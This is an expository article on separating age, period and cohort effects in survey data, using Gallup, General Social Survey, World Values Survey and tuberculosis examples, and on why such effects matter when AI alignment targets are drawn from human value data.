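# Separating age, period and cohort effects when inferring how human values are changing for AI alignment

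## Age, period and cohort effects, and why alignment work needs them

Age-period-cohort analysis is a branch of social statistics used to try to explain why people of different ages, or people asked in different years, give different answers to the same question. Demographers, epidemiologists and sociologists developed it to study subjects such as disease, voting and religious belief. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act on the values people intend them to have, face the same problem when they take those values from surveys, ratings or texts. They have to decide whose values these are and what date they belong to.

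In May 2026, the polling firm Gallup asked American adults whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable. Among those aged 18 to 34, 81% said yes, compared with 64% of those aged 35 to 54 and 48% of those aged 55 and over (Gallup, 2026). Why are the older respondents less accepting?

If people become less accepting as they age, today's 25-year-olds will answer like today's 60-year-olds once they reach 60, and the national figure will stay roughly where it is. If people instead form their views when young and keep them, the same 25-year-olds will still be highly accepting in 2060, and the national figure will climb as older Americans die. Court rulings, news and public argument may also be changing everyone's views, in which case the poll was taken while all three groups were still changing.

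A change that affects all ages equally cannot by itself create a gap between age groups at a single point in time, but it can shift the level of every group. Newsday reports that about four in ten adults found same-sex relations acceptable in 2001, 71% in 2022 and 62% in 2026, which Gallup describes as the lowest figure since 2016. The recent fall is hard to explain by generational turnover, because few Americans died or came of age in those four years. Those coming of age were also probably more accepting than those dying, so turnover should have raised the figure slightly. Unless the samples were misleading, many people changed their answers.

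Gallup had earlier used the age gap to forecast that support should grow again in the coming decades, provided that younger adults and the generations after them stay as supportive. The size of the gap is also less certain than its direction. In the May 2025 survey, Gallup found 76% acceptance in the youngest group and 57% in the oldest, a gap of 19 points. A year later the gap was 33 points. Each age group is only part of one national sample, so much of that increase may be chance.

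### The three effects

An *age effect* is a difference in values due to how long people have lived. Pew Research Center gives voting as an example in a 2015 guide to generational analysis. Young adults vote less than older adults, but Baby Boomers (Americans born from 1946 to 1964) also voted less when they were young, and they are now among the most likely to vote.

A *period effect* is a difference due to the date of measurement, shared by people of all ages. Trust in government fell across every American generation in the early to mid-1970s, around Watergate and the end of the Vietnam War, and had not recovered by the time Pew published its guide. Other period effects fade. The surge of patriotism and unity after the attacks of September 11, 2001 did not last, although Americans continued to give priority to fighting terrorism.

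A *cohort* is the people born in a given year or span of years, and a *cohort effect* is a lasting difference between cohorts. Pew's example is the Great Depression, which helped make a cohort of Americans strong Democrats for decades. The named generations are broad cohorts. In everyday speech, people use "generation" to mean a cohort, but the encyclopedia article *Cohort Analysis* recommends keeping that word for the relation between parents and children, because it has so many other meanings.

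Cohort effects often start as period effects. An event affects everyone, but it affects people in their teens and twenties more strongly, and its effect on them lasts.

Opinion on marijuana shows how easily one effect can be mistaken for another. Pew found that support for legalization fell from 47% to 17% among Boomers between 1978 and 1990, which could reflect ageing. But support also fell in the generation before them, from an already low 25% to 14%, and in 1990 only 21% of Generation X, whose oldest members were then in their early to mid-twenties, favored legalization. In 1973, at a comparable age, 43% of Boomers had. Pew reads this as a sign that the mood of the 1980s mattered, and by 2015 support among Boomers was back up to 50%. Generation X may instead have been a more cautious cohort. Its own later rise to 52% makes that explanation less convincing, but survey data alone can never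 fully rule out such explanations, because the year and a person's birth year together determine that person's age.

### Three kinds of data, and a table to hold them

A *snapshot* is a survey or dataset collected at one date, such as Gallup's poll of May 2026.

A *repeated survey* puts the same questions to new samples at several dates. The General Social Survey in the United States has done this since the early 1970s. Downey, in *You Would Choose Now*, uses its question about whether homeowners should be free to refuse a buyer because of race. About 65% preferred a law allowing that in 1973, and fewer than 20% did in 2024. Each survey samples different people, but an analyst can follow a cohort by selecting respondents with the same birth years each time. Downey does so and finds that newer cohorts are less willing to allow discrimination. He also finds that cohorts shifted as the years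 passed, which he calls a period effect. His analysis doesn't separate out ageing, so any age effect is included in the cohort and period effects.

A *panel* questions the same people at several dates. Of the three designs, only a panel can show that a particular person's answer changed, whereas a repeated survey can show only that the average changed.

Researchers usually arrange such data in a *Lexis table*, named after the German statistician Wilhelm Lexis, with age groups in the rows and years in the columns. Each cell normally holds a result, such as the percentage of people who find something acceptable. The cells below hold approximate birth years instead, to show where each cohort appears.

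| Age | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | **1961–70** | 1971–80 | 1981–90 | 1991–2000 |
| 30–39 | 1951–60 | **1961–70** | 1971–80 | 1981–90 |
| 40–49 | 1941–50 | 1951–60 | **1961–70** | 1971–80 |
| 50–59 | 1931–40 | 1941–50 | 1951–60 | **1961–70** |

Each column of the table is a snapshot of one year, in which older people also come from earlier cohorts. Each row holds age constant and compares different cohorts in different years. Pew Research Center now requires this kind of comparison, contrasting generations only where it has past data showing them at similar stages of life. The bold diagonal follows people born in the 1960s from their twenties to their fifties, so both their age and the calendar year advance. Moving in any direction through the table changes at least two of age, period and cohort.

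### Tuberculosis, generations and social change

The classic example of how one year's figures can mislead is Wade Hampton Frost's study of tuberculosis. Frost, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University, had death rates from the disease in Massachusetts from 1880 to 1930. In 1930 the rates were highest between the ages of 50 and 60, whereas in 1880 adult mortality had first peaked in the twenties. For some years, Frost had taken the high death rates among older people to mean that tuberculosis could no longer kill many vigorous young adults and had become a disease of people whose resistance was failing.

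Frost then rearranged the table to follow each cohort as it aged. He traced the children aged 0 to 9 in 1880 to ages 10 to 19 in 1890, 20 to 29 in 1900, and so on down the diagonal, and he did the same for later cohorts. In *The Age Selection of Mortality From Tuberculosis in Successive Decades*, Frost (1939) reported that adult mortality in each cohort had been highest between 20 and 30 and had declined after that. The people in their fifties in 1930 had already lived through higher rates. Their rates looked high only in comparison with those of younger cohorts, who had faced less tuberculosis at every age, so the 1930 age curve did not show how mortality changed over any cohort's life.

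The paper appeared in 1939, the year after Frost died. As Comstock (2001) points out in *Cohort analysis*, he was not the first to analyze cohorts. Frost himself credited the Norwegian physician K. F. Andvord with noticing the same regularity in 1930. But it was Frost's paper that drew attention to the method.

Later work has weakened this famous example. *Year of Birth Effects in the Historical Decline of Tuberculosis Mortality* re-examined the old records, added others, and used single years of data where earlier researchers had used scattered or grouped ones. Where the start of the decline was visible, it came in many age groups at once, which looks like a period effect. Women showed little sign of the supposed cohort pattern. The paper also describes two earlier statistical analyses of the Massachusetts deaths. One assumed that cohort effects were negligible among the early cohorts, and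 it found a steady fall from period to period. The other assumed that the two youngest age groups had similar age effects, and it found strong cohort effects with almost no period effect. They got different results from the same deaths because they made different assumptions. Frost's warning about snapshots still holds, since the 1930 curve is a poor guide to how risk changes over a life whichever analysis is right. But the cohort patterns are now doubtful support for other researchers' explanation of the decline, that better conditions in early life had lowered each new cohort's risk at every age.

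In sociology, the idea of cohorts goes back to Karl Mannheim's 1927 essay on generations, which was published in English in 1952. According to Fosse and Winship's (2019) summary in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, Mannheim held that societies change partly because each cohort acquires different values and beliefs and keeps them until death. He thought that the earliest impressions went deepest and that people began to really question things at about 17. He also thought that young people's political leanings depend on the circumstances they grow up in, and that the young are not progressive by nature. On this view, an age gap like Gallup's reflects the particular cohorts surveyed rather than a general tendency of young people.

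The demographer Norman Ryder turned this into a research program in 1965 with his essay *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (republished in 1985). He described a "demographic metabolism" in which a society outlives its members by taking in new cohorts each year. Each new cohort can bring change because its schooling, peers and historical experience differ from those of the cohort before. Public opinion can therefore reverse without anyone changing their mind. Ryder had a narrower aim than many who cite him. Fosse (2023) notes that he compared change within cohorts to change between them and did not try to separate out a period effect.

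### What age, year and birth year stand for

Age, calendar year and birth year are labels for the things that change people's values. Fosse and Winship illustrate this with vocabulary scores. Age stands for years of learning new words and, later in life, for cognitive decline. Period stands for radio, television and the internet, which have reduced reading. Birth year stands mostly for the expansion of higher education, which reached later cohorts more than earlier ones. They add that the three variables make poor causes themselves, because no intervention could change someone's cohort without also changing their age or the date.

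Ryder had said much the same of cohorts. Smith (2020), in *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis*, quotes his description of such categories as "surrogate indices for the common experiences of many persons". Smith's best example is American women, who gained the vote nationally in 1920. The sociologists Glenn Firebaugh and Kevin Chen studied elections from 1952 to 1988 and found that the longer a cohort of women had lived without the vote, the less likely its members were to vote for the rest of their lives, compared with men of the same generation. There was no such gap among women who were small children in 1920 or not yet born. Birth year mattered here because it indicated how long a woman had lived under a rule that barred her from voting.

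The voting gap between cohorts closed because its cause had ended. Extending the trend across birth years would have predicted that women would pull further and further ahead of men. Extrapolating a cohort effect in moral attitudes carries the same risk. If the effect comes from schooling, or from having openly gay classmates, it will continue into the next cohort only if that cohort has similar schooling or classmates.

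### Why alignment work meets the question

An *alignment target* is the set of values, preferences or rules that developers mean an AI system to follow. Developers write some targets down as principles and derive others from data. In one common training method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model toward the kind of answer those people preferred. Each comparison is made by a person of a particular age on a particular date. The model's earlier training draws on text written over many years by authors whose birth dates are mostly unrecorded, so nobody can fill in a Lexis table for that text.

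Suppose a developer had asked Gallup's question in May 2026 using only raters under 35. If those raters resembled Gallup's respondents of the same age, the data would show 81% acceptance, 19 points above the national figure. Recruiting older raters, or giving their answers more weight, would correct this, and the developer wouldn't need to know why the age groups differ.

The developer has to separate age, period and cohort effects to judge how long the result will stay true. If the age effect is strong, the young raters' answers will change as they get older. If the gap is a cohort effect, their answers give some indication of the country's views in 2060. Period effects can make any set of answers out of date quite soon. For example, representative samples collected in 2022 and 2026 would have differed by nine points.

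Some researchers want the alignment target to follow values as they change, or even to anticipate changes. ProgressGym, for instance, uses centuries of historical text to study how models might track moral change, and other proposals involve forecasting values. Such work has to address age, period and cohort effects, because inferring where values are heading from a difference between young and old people, or between old and new texts, requires an assumption about what caused the difference. A developer who wants a system to follow the current population's present views does not need that assumption, at least until the data need replacing.

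## What a snapshot, a repeated survey and a panel can each show

Any two of age, year and birth year determine the third, so nobody can compare people who differ in age alone. Researchers therefore need an assumption about what causes an age gap. A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data would settle its value under the researcher's assumed model. The separate trends for age, period and cohort are not identified. Researchers have discussed this *identification problem* since the 1870s, according to the psychologist Julia Rohrer's introduction to the subject in the LIFE Newsletter (2025).

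### Three slopes and two numbers

Suppose that a survey scores people's tolerance from 0 to 100, and that age, period and cohort each change the average score along a straight line. The *slope* of an effect is this straight-line part. Let *a* be the number of points that one more year of age adds, *p* the number that one more calendar year adds, and *c* the number that being born a year later adds. Any of them can be negative. Then:

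average score = constant + a × age + p × year + c × birth year

Since birth year equals year minus age, the last term is the same as c × (year − age). Multiplying it out and collecting terms gives:

average score = constant + (a − c) × age + (p + c) × year

The equation no longer contains birth year, but the slope for birth year is now part of the other two coefficients. An analyst can estimate the two numbers in brackets, but they cannot determine three unknown slopes. Removing a different variable does not help. If the equation keeps age and birth year instead, the two numbers are a + p and p + c.

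The scores in the Lexis table below are invented, with a + p set to 0.2 points a year and p + c set to 0.5. The bold diagonal follows people born in 1970.

| Age | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **50** | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| 30 | 47 | **52** | 57 | 62 |
| 40 | 44 | 49 | **54** | 59 |
| 50 | 41 | 46 | 51 | **56** |

Each column is a snapshot, in which the score drops by 3 points for every ten years of age, or 0.3 points a year. The 30-year-olds are older than the 20-year-olds but were also born earlier, so this yearly change is a − c.

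Along the diagonal, people born in 1970 gain 2 points a decade. They get older as the date advances, so their yearly gain of 0.2 is a + p. Along a row, age stays the same while the date and the birth year both advance. The gain there is 5 points a decade, so p + c is 0.5 a year. *Dissecting the Lexis Table* (Fosse 2023) matches columns, diagonals and rows to the slopes in the same way. An analyst can work out any one of the three figures from the other two, since 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

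### What each kind of data settles

Someone with only the 2020 column would know that tolerance is 0.3 points lower for each extra year of age. That pattern fits at least three different trends. If a and p are zero and c is 0.3, society is becoming more tolerant, because people of any given age score 0.3 points higher each year. If a is −0.3 and the other two slopes are zero, people lose tolerance as they age, later cohorts do the same, and 40-year-olds score the same in every year. If a is zero, c is 0.3 and p is −0.5, tolerance at every age falls by 0.2 points a year, even though the young are always the most tolerant. A snapshot therefore can't show even the direction of the trend, and this can matter in practice. In Gallup's polls, national acceptance of same-sex relations fell between 2022 and 2026, yet in 2026 young adults were still far more accepting than older ones.

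A repeated survey does show the direction of change, because it records how people of the same age answer in different years. In the example, p + c is 0.5, so tolerance is rising at every age. Epidemiologists call this sum the "net drift" and use it to summarize trends in death rates, as in *The end of the decline in cervical cancer mortality in Spain*. The net drift equals the trend of the whole population only while the mix of ages stays constant. If the average age rose by two years over a decade, the population's score would rise by 4.4 points rather than 5, because older people score lower. A repeated survey still can't show whether scores are rising at each age because the times are changing everyone, because later cohorts differ from earlier ones, or both.

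A panel that follows one cohort gives only the sum a + p. Treating that sum as the effect of ageing assumes that p is zero, which researchers can easily do without noticing. For example, Roemer, Bonner and colleagues point out in *Beyond age and generations* that personality researchers have concentrated on age differences and hardly examined period differences.

The three comparisons can give very different results in real data. The General Social Survey asks Americans whether most people can be trusted, and Fosse fitted a model to 41,126 answers given between 1972 and 2018. For 2005 to 2009, the fitted share who trust others is 22% among people aged 18 to 22 and 36% among those aged 83 and over. In this snapshot, trust is higher at older ages, but among people born from 1912 to 1916, the share fell as they grew older, from 49% in the early 1970s, when they were about 60, to 39% in the late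 1990s. Among people aged 38 to 42 at the time of the survey, it fell from 52% in the early 1970s to 30% in the late 2010s.

The slopes for the whole dataset agree with these examples. On the log-odds scale, which statisticians use to model percentages, the slope is +0.485 across ages within a survey, −0.192 within cohorts and −0.677 for people of the same age over time. Older people were therefore more trusting than younger people within a survey, even though cohorts became less trusting as they aged. That decline doesn't show that ageing reduces trust, because ageing may well have increased it while events since the 1970s reduced it by more.

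Ryder thought researchers should stop at descriptions of this kind. He called the problem of separating the three contributions "a question without an answer", according to *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis* (Fosse and Winship, 2023). The paper follows his advice in describing how strongly Americans identify with a political party. Attachment rose within cohorts over time, but later cohorts were less attached than earlier ones had been at the same age. Both findings hold without any assumption about which effects caused them. They show what happened, but not whether ageing itself strengthens party loyalty.

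### Three stories that fit the same table

A repeated survey can supply both numbers in the tolerance table, but they don't settle which explanation is right. Each row below could fully account for them.

| Story | a | p | c | What would be happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No age effect | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | The times make everyone more tolerant, and later cohorts are also more tolerant than earlier ones. |
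| No period effect | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | People become more tolerant as they age, and later cohorts are much more tolerant than earlier ones. |
| No cohort effect | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | Ageing makes people less tolerant, but the times make everyone more tolerant by a larger amount. |

Comparing any two cells shows that the stories fit. For example, the 20-year-olds of 1990 score 50 and the 50-year-olds of 2010 score 51. The second group is 30 years older, answered 20 years later and was born 10 years earlier. With no age effect, the difference is 20 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.3 = 1. With no period effect, it is 30 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.5 = 1. With no cohort effect, it is −30 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.5 = 1.

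The stories still differ on whether growing older makes people more tolerant, less tolerant or neither, and on whether someone born in 2000 is different in any lasting way from someone born in 1970. Their forecasts are identical if all the trends continue in straight lines, but not if, say, the period trend stops.

There are infinitely many other stories. To make one, take any set of slopes that fits, add a number v to both a and c, and subtract v from p. The predicted score then changes by:

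v × age − v × year + v × birth year = v × (age + birth year − year) = 0

The change is zero for everyone because age plus birth year always equals the survey year. Adding 0.2 in this way turns the story with no age effect into the one with no period effect, and subtracting 0.3 turns it into the one with no cohort effect.

Matsumoto (2023), in *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis*, created artificial data from thirteen combinations of age, period and cohort slopes. With only linear effects, three pairs of combinations produced identical data. This can happen because the survey year equals the birth year plus age. A period effect of 0.1 a year therefore produces the same scores as an age effect and a cohort effect of 0.1 a year each, with no period effect.

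### Why more data do not help

A larger sample makes the estimates of a + p and p + c more precise. With a few hundred respondents, an analyst might be unsure whether p + c is 0.3 or 0.7. With ten million, the analyst could be confident that it is 0.5, but the three stories would fit exactly as well as before. In *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, Fosse and Winship (2019) distinguish sampling error, which comes from having a limited number of observations, from an identification problem, which remains even with an infinite number.

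In a panel, each participant's birth year is fixed, so it cannot explain a change in that person's answers. But participants age only as the calendar advances, so the change gives a + p rather than the effect of ageing alone. With several cohorts, an analyst can also compare people who reached the same age in different years, which gives p + c. A repeated survey already provides both sums. In the LIFE Newsletter, Rohrer imagines a study that observes everyone in a population for their entire lives, and even that study would not separate the three slopes.

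Graphs don't solve the problem either. Rohrer simulated data with an age slope of 0.4, a period slope of −0.3 and a cohort slope of 0.5, then plotted the results against age. The lines joining points from the same cohort rose by 0.1 per year of age, while those joining points from the same calendar year fell by 0.1. Both look like age effects, but neither is close to the true age slope of 0.4.

*Age-period cohort models* (Fannon and Nielsen, 2018) cites work showing that recording birth year as well as age and survey year makes no difference to the identification problem. A 35-year-old interviewed in 2025 could have been born in 1989 or 1990, so age and birth year in whole numbers do not always add up to the survey year. Software may be able to use this mismatch to calculate separate slopes for all three, but the mismatch is only rounding, and exact dates would remove it.

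Software can also hide the difficulty. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (Luo and Hodges, 2019) explains that when a standard regression includes categories for age, period and cohort, a statistics program will either report an error or drop one category and estimate the rest. Dropping a category imposes a *constraint*, an added assumption that makes the model return one set of effects. The output looks like a finding even though the constraint is arbitrary. Some estimators impose constraints that are even harder to see.

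### The solution line

The *solution line* is the set of all combinations of slopes that fit the data equally well. Fosse and Winship explain it geometrically in their review of the field. Each possible set of slopes can be pictured as a point in a room, where a is the distance along one wall, p is the distance along the adjoining wall, and c is the height above the floor. Negative values lie beyond the walls and below the floor. The points where a + p is 0.2 form a flat sheet, and the points where p + c is 0.5 form another. The true slopes must lie on both sheets, so they lie somewhere on the straight line where the sheets cross.

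The line can also be drawn on a flat graph, with p on the horizontal axis, a scale for a on the left and a scale for c on the right. Since c is always 0.3 larger than a, 0.3 on the right-hand scale is level with 0 on the left. The solution line slopes down from left to right, and each increase of 0.1 in p lowers both a and c by 0.1. The solution with no period effect is at p = 0, the one with no age effect is at p = 0.2, and the one with no cohort effect is at p = 0.5. The data alone give no reason to prefer one point on the line to another, so favoring some of them requires outside knowledge.

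Data that narrow the possible slopes to a line rule out a great deal, including some combinations of positive and negative slopes. In the example, a + p is positive, so ageing and the passing years can't both be lowering tolerance. Because p + c is positive, the passing years and later birth can't both be lowering it either. And because c is larger than a, ageing can't be raising tolerance while later birth lowers it. This removes four of the eight combinations. Fosse and Winship show that between two and four can survive, depending on where the line lies. With real data, the line has sampling error, so these exclusions are less secure when one of the sums is close to zero.

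The data usually can't show whether a single slope is positive or negative. Fannon and Nielsen give a numerical example in which slopes of 3 for age, 0 for period and 1 for cohort produce the same data as slopes of 0, 3 and −2, so the cohort effect could be rising or falling. Published studies often graph each effect separately, and Fannon and Nielsen warn that none of these graphs can support a conclusion by itself, because its slope depends on what the researcher assumed about the other effects.

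Outside knowledge can rule out part of the line. In the tolerance example, p can be negative only if a is above 0.2 and c is above 0.5. A researcher with good reasons to think that ageing does not increase tolerance could therefore reject negative values of p. Bounding analysis uses this kind of reasoning.

### Curvature and fitted values

Real effects rarely follow straight lines. *Curvature* is an effect's departure from its straight-line trend, and researchers can identify it from the data if the age, period and cohort effects add together without interacting.

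Suppose everyone in the tolerance table scored 4 points higher in 2010, perhaps because of a news event, and scores matched the original table again by 2020. The 20-year-olds would score 50, 55, 64 and 65 over the four surveys, and the 50-year-olds would score 41, 46, 55 and 56. The increase appears in one whole column, so it must be a period effect. An age effect would raise the same row in every year, and a cohort effect would raise a diagonal.

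The same example shows why the identification problem does not affect curvature. The 20-year-olds gained 9 points between 2000 and 2010 and 1 point between 2010 and 2020, so the second gain was 8 points smaller. Adding a straight-line trend to the period effect would change both gains by the same amount and leave the difference at 8. Fannon and Nielsen suggest such comparisons for economic questions, such as whether consumption changed differently from 2008 to 2009 than from 2007 to 2008. A researcher can likewise test whether values departed from their earlier trend after a court ruling, without separating the three slopes. The comparison can show that the trend changed at that date, but not that the ruling changed it, since other events in the same year could have had the same effect.

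Curvature doesn't reveal the whole course of an effect, though. Suppose that the age effect is 2 points above its straight line at age 20, 4 points below it at 40 and 2 points above it at 60. What this means for people's lives depends on the slope:

| Story | Change from age 20 to 40 | Change from age 40 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| No age slope (a = 0) | −6 | +6 |
| No period slope (a = 0.2) | −2 | +10 |
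| No cohort slope (a = −0.3) | −12 | 0 |

In every row, the second change is 12 points higher than the first. The data can therefore show that the age effect bends upward around 40, but not whether ageing makes people more tolerant after 40, because in the last row it has no effect. Anyone reporting that "tolerance dips in middle age" would need to make an assumption about the slope, because the data establish only the curvature.

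The data also identify the fitted values, which are the model's scores for each cell of the table. Every point on the solution line gives the same fitted values, so a close fit is no evidence for one set of slopes over another. A researcher can still use an age-period-cohort model to estimate how 35-year-olds would have answered in 2015, between two surveys, without deciding what caused their answers.

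*Using smoothing splines to resolve the curvature identifiability problem in age-period-cohort models* (2021) shows that curvatures have an identification problem of their own when the age groups and the gaps between surveys have different widths, as when a survey takes place every ten years but reports ages in five-year groups. This can produce spurious cycles in the estimates. The paper's method favors smooth curves, which is another assumption, although often a reasonable one. Where possible, it is simpler to group ages and years in equal intervals.

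### When the effects interact

The claims so far about curvature assume that the effects add together, so that a period effect changes people of all ages by the same amount. This is doubtful for values, because a public campaign may persuade many 20-year-olds but few 60-year-olds. The period effect would then depend on age, which statisticians call an *interaction*.

Some interactions are impossible to tell apart from curvature. Since birth year equals year minus age, its square is:

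birth year² = year² − 2 × age × year + age²

The middle term multiplies age by year, so it is an interaction between them. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model* (2019) uses this expansion to show that a curved cohort effect contains an age-by-period interaction. It then argues against the usual model's assumption that cohort effects are separate from age and period.

The equation also works in the other direction. Rearranging it gives:

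age × year = ½ × (age² + year² − birth year²)

Suppose ageing and the times interact in this way, but an analyst fits a model with no interactions. The model can still fit the data perfectly if its age, period and cohort effects are curved. The analyst would then report three curved effects, when in fact the times affected older and younger people differently.

Willard Rodgers warned sociologists in 1982 that they could not rule out interactions in advance. But Fosse and Winship note that each interaction added to the model adds another quantity that researchers cannot identify from the data. This is largely why most researchers leave interactions out. Many interactions are easier to notice than the one above, because they raise or lower particular cells in ways that no sum of age, period and cohort effects can match. In *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*, Fosse and Winship therefore keep separate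 terms for individual cells. These terms let a researcher see when one cohort departs from the pattern in a single decade, which the average curves would hide.

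## Making value data from different years comparable

Methods for separating age, period and cohort effects use the numbers in the Lexis table, which don't show how researchers collected them. If a survey changes its method between two dates, any resulting difference in answers looks like a period effect, because everyone questioned at the later date answers under the new method. If the new method affects young people more than old people, the difference can also look like a cohort effect.

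### A missing word

In 1988 the General Social Survey first asked Americans whether they agreed that "Homosexual couples should have the right to marry one another". In 2020 its staff discovered that the word "should" had been missing from the question from 2006 to 2018. Without "should", the sentence can be taken as a statement about the law. After the Supreme Court established the right in 2015, even an opponent of same-sex marriage could truthfully agree with the statement.

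The survey restored the word in 2021, and approval was 64.4%, compared with 67.6% in 2018. In *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes*, Rosenfeld (2023) rechecked a trend he had published without knowing of the error. He had estimated that approval rose by 1.88 percentage points a year up to 2018, the fastest change of any attitude in the survey. Using only the original wording, and data up to 2022, he got 1.67 points, still about five times the average of 0.34 points for 504 questions. Using only the altered wording, he got 2.68 points, perhaps because people were partly reporting the law, which was changing faster than opinion.

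The correction from 1.88 to 1.67 doesn't isolate the effect of the missing word. Approval rose by about 56 points in both series, but the corrected one runs four years longer, which by itself lowers the yearly rate. The 3.2-point drop between 2018 and 2021 doesn't isolate the effect of wording either, because the survey also changed its interviewing method in 2021. A survey can measure that effect directly by putting each version of a question to a random half of the same sample.

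Checking old questionnaires for changes is tedious but feasible. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), a study of how well language models represent cultural change, builds its benchmark from 13 World Values Survey items. Two of those items differed between survey rounds.

### From interviewers to the web

The research organization NORC conducted the General Social Survey mainly in person until 2018. During the pandemic it switched to web questionnaires with some telephone interviews, and since 2022 it has combined web, in-person and telephone responses. A survey's *mode*, the way people take it, can affect who responds and what they say.

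NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* reviewed 163 questions and classed 23 as likely to be sensitive to mode. Web respondents expressed less confidence in some institutions. They also reported much less religious activity and belief, so moving the survey to the web could be mistaken for a sudden loss of faith. For the question about the ideal number of children, the web page displays "as many as you want" as an option, whereas interviewers record that answer only if someone volunteers it. NORC put the marriage question in the less sensitive group, which gives some reason to attribute the 2021 drop to its wording rather than to mode.

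These comparisons mix the effect of answering on a screen with differences between the people who do so and those who don't. *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that helps separate the two. In 2022 NORC randomly assigned households to be offered either a web questionnaire or an in-person interview first, then offered the other mode to nonrespondents (only a subsample of them in the web-first group). When the researchers counted only first-mode responses, 30% of answer categories differed significantly between the two groups. The early web respondents were more often white, married and college-educated. With follow-up responses included, fewer than 4% of categories differed significantly, which is about what chance would produce.

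The order of the two modes therefore matters little when a survey uses both. But measuring a trend that starts before 2020 requires comparing the mixed survey with the old in-person one. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* comes closer to that comparison. It split the 2022 and 2024 respondents into those who answered on the web and those who answered in person or by telephone, weighted both groups to match the same population, and compared each with the results for 2016 to 2018. On 70% of 143 attitude questions, the in-person and telephone answers were closer to the earlier results than the web answers were. Some of the apparent change since 2018 may therefore come from the web questionnaire. But the answers closer to the earlier results aren't necessarily more accurate, since attitudes may really have changed.

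*Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Mixed-Mode Survey Designs on Item Measurement* (Wright, Tomova and colleagues, 2026) found only small mode effects on sensitive questions and little change in how variables were related. This is reassuring for a study of whether religious people hold different views on abortion, but less so for a study of trends. At the average rate of 0.34 points a year, a false shift of one point is as large as about three years of real change. In *What's New in 2024*, NORC asks anyone using the 2021, 2022 and 2024 data to warn readers that changes since earlier years may come from the new methods.

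### When the translation changes

The largest false changes on record may come from translation. In the World Values Survey of 2001, 99% of Vietnamese respondents approved of having the army rule. About five years later, a third did. The sociologist Charles Kurzman wrote in Good Authority that the 2001 questionnaire had asked about "the role of the military", so people may have been praising the army. He could not find the later Vietnamese questionnaire, but changes in other countries fit the same explanation. In Iran, support for army rule fell from five sixths to a third after the survey replaced a phrase meaning "strong government" with one meaning "military government". In Peru, the share who thought children should learn unselfishness rose from 16% to 50% in five years, after the translation of "unselfishness" changed from "thinking of others, altruism" to "solidarity".

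Generational turnover is far too slow to explain any of these shifts. An analyst who finds a jump that large should check the questionnaire before looking for a historical cause. Sometimes the questionnaire is missing, as in Pakistan, where support for army rule fell from 40% in 1997 to 4% in 2001. A military coup took place between the two surveys, and Kurzman could not determine whether opinions or the translation had changed. A steady result does not prove that a translation is sound either. Indonesian support stayed near 95% in both rounds, but both questionnaires had asked about rules for the armed forces instead of rule by the army.

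### Who answered

In 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, announced a "Quiet Revival" in the churches. Its surveys, conducted by the polling firm YouGov, appeared to show that churchgoing among 18-to-24-year-olds had risen from 4% in 2018 to 16% in 2024, as Fowle recounts in Premier Christianity.

The Bible Society withdrew the report about a year later. According to NatCen's *No revival in sight*, YouGov had found apparently fraudulent responses. Mbakwe reports in *'Frustrating and disappointing'* that YouGov had mistakenly not switched on the checks that remove people living abroad, repeat entries and careless answers. The British Social Attitudes survey, which draws random samples, found in autumn 2025 that monthly attendance among Christians had fallen in every age group since 2017, NatCen reported. Pew Research Center had already criticized the Bible Society's reliance on people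 who volunteer for surveys, according to Christian Today's *Bible Society withdraws 'Quiet Revival' report as it admits data was 'faulty'*. AI developers often recruit annotators, the people who judge models' answers, in much the same way.

Even an honestly collected sample can change in makeup over time. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed a Dutch panel from 2008 to 2020. The 6,700 people who answered the value questions in 2008 had an average age of 46.3. The 1,599 who answered in all seven rounds had been 50.0 on average in 2008. The researchers analyzed only those 1,599, so dropout could not create a false change. If an analyst had instead compared everyone from 2008 with those still present in 2020, and tolerance fell by 0.3 points per year of age, as it does within each survey in the invented table above, the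 3.7-year difference in starting age would have lowered the later average by about 1.1 points.

People who don't finish a survey may also differ in their values from those who do. Religion Watch's *Current Research* describes an analysis of an apparent drop in intense religiosity in 2021. Disadvantaged and disconnected people were less likely to finish web surveys, and after allowing for this, the analyst found no drop.

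In international data, the countries surveyed also change over time. *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* (2022), which tracks support for personal freedom and equality, includes only the 74 countries whose World Values Survey data span at least 15 years between 1995 and 2020. It excludes countries with shorter records because they could make values look more stable than they were.

### Testing whether a scale has kept its meaning

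Surveys often measure a value with several questions and combine the answers. The European Social Survey measures *universalism*, or concern for all people and for nature, by describing three people. One wants everyone treated equally, one tries to understand people different from themselves, and one cares for the environment. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale.

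A scale has *measurement invariance* if people with the same underlying value would be expected to give the same answers whatever group they belong to. The groups can be years, countries or generations. For each question, the usual model is:

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The *loading* is the number of points by which the answer rises when the underlying value rises by one unit. The *intercept* is the expected answer from someone whose value is zero. Researchers test for three levels of invariance:

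| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure the value | Only the general structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the value relates to other variables |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Averages, and therefore trends |

Suppose years of climate news lead people to rate themselves half a point higher on caring for the environment, one of three questions used to measure universalism, although their universalism hasn't changed. The average of the three answers rises by about 0.17 points, and a researcher who looks only at that average will report a change in values. A test of scalar invariance can detect the problem because only one of the three intercepts has moved.

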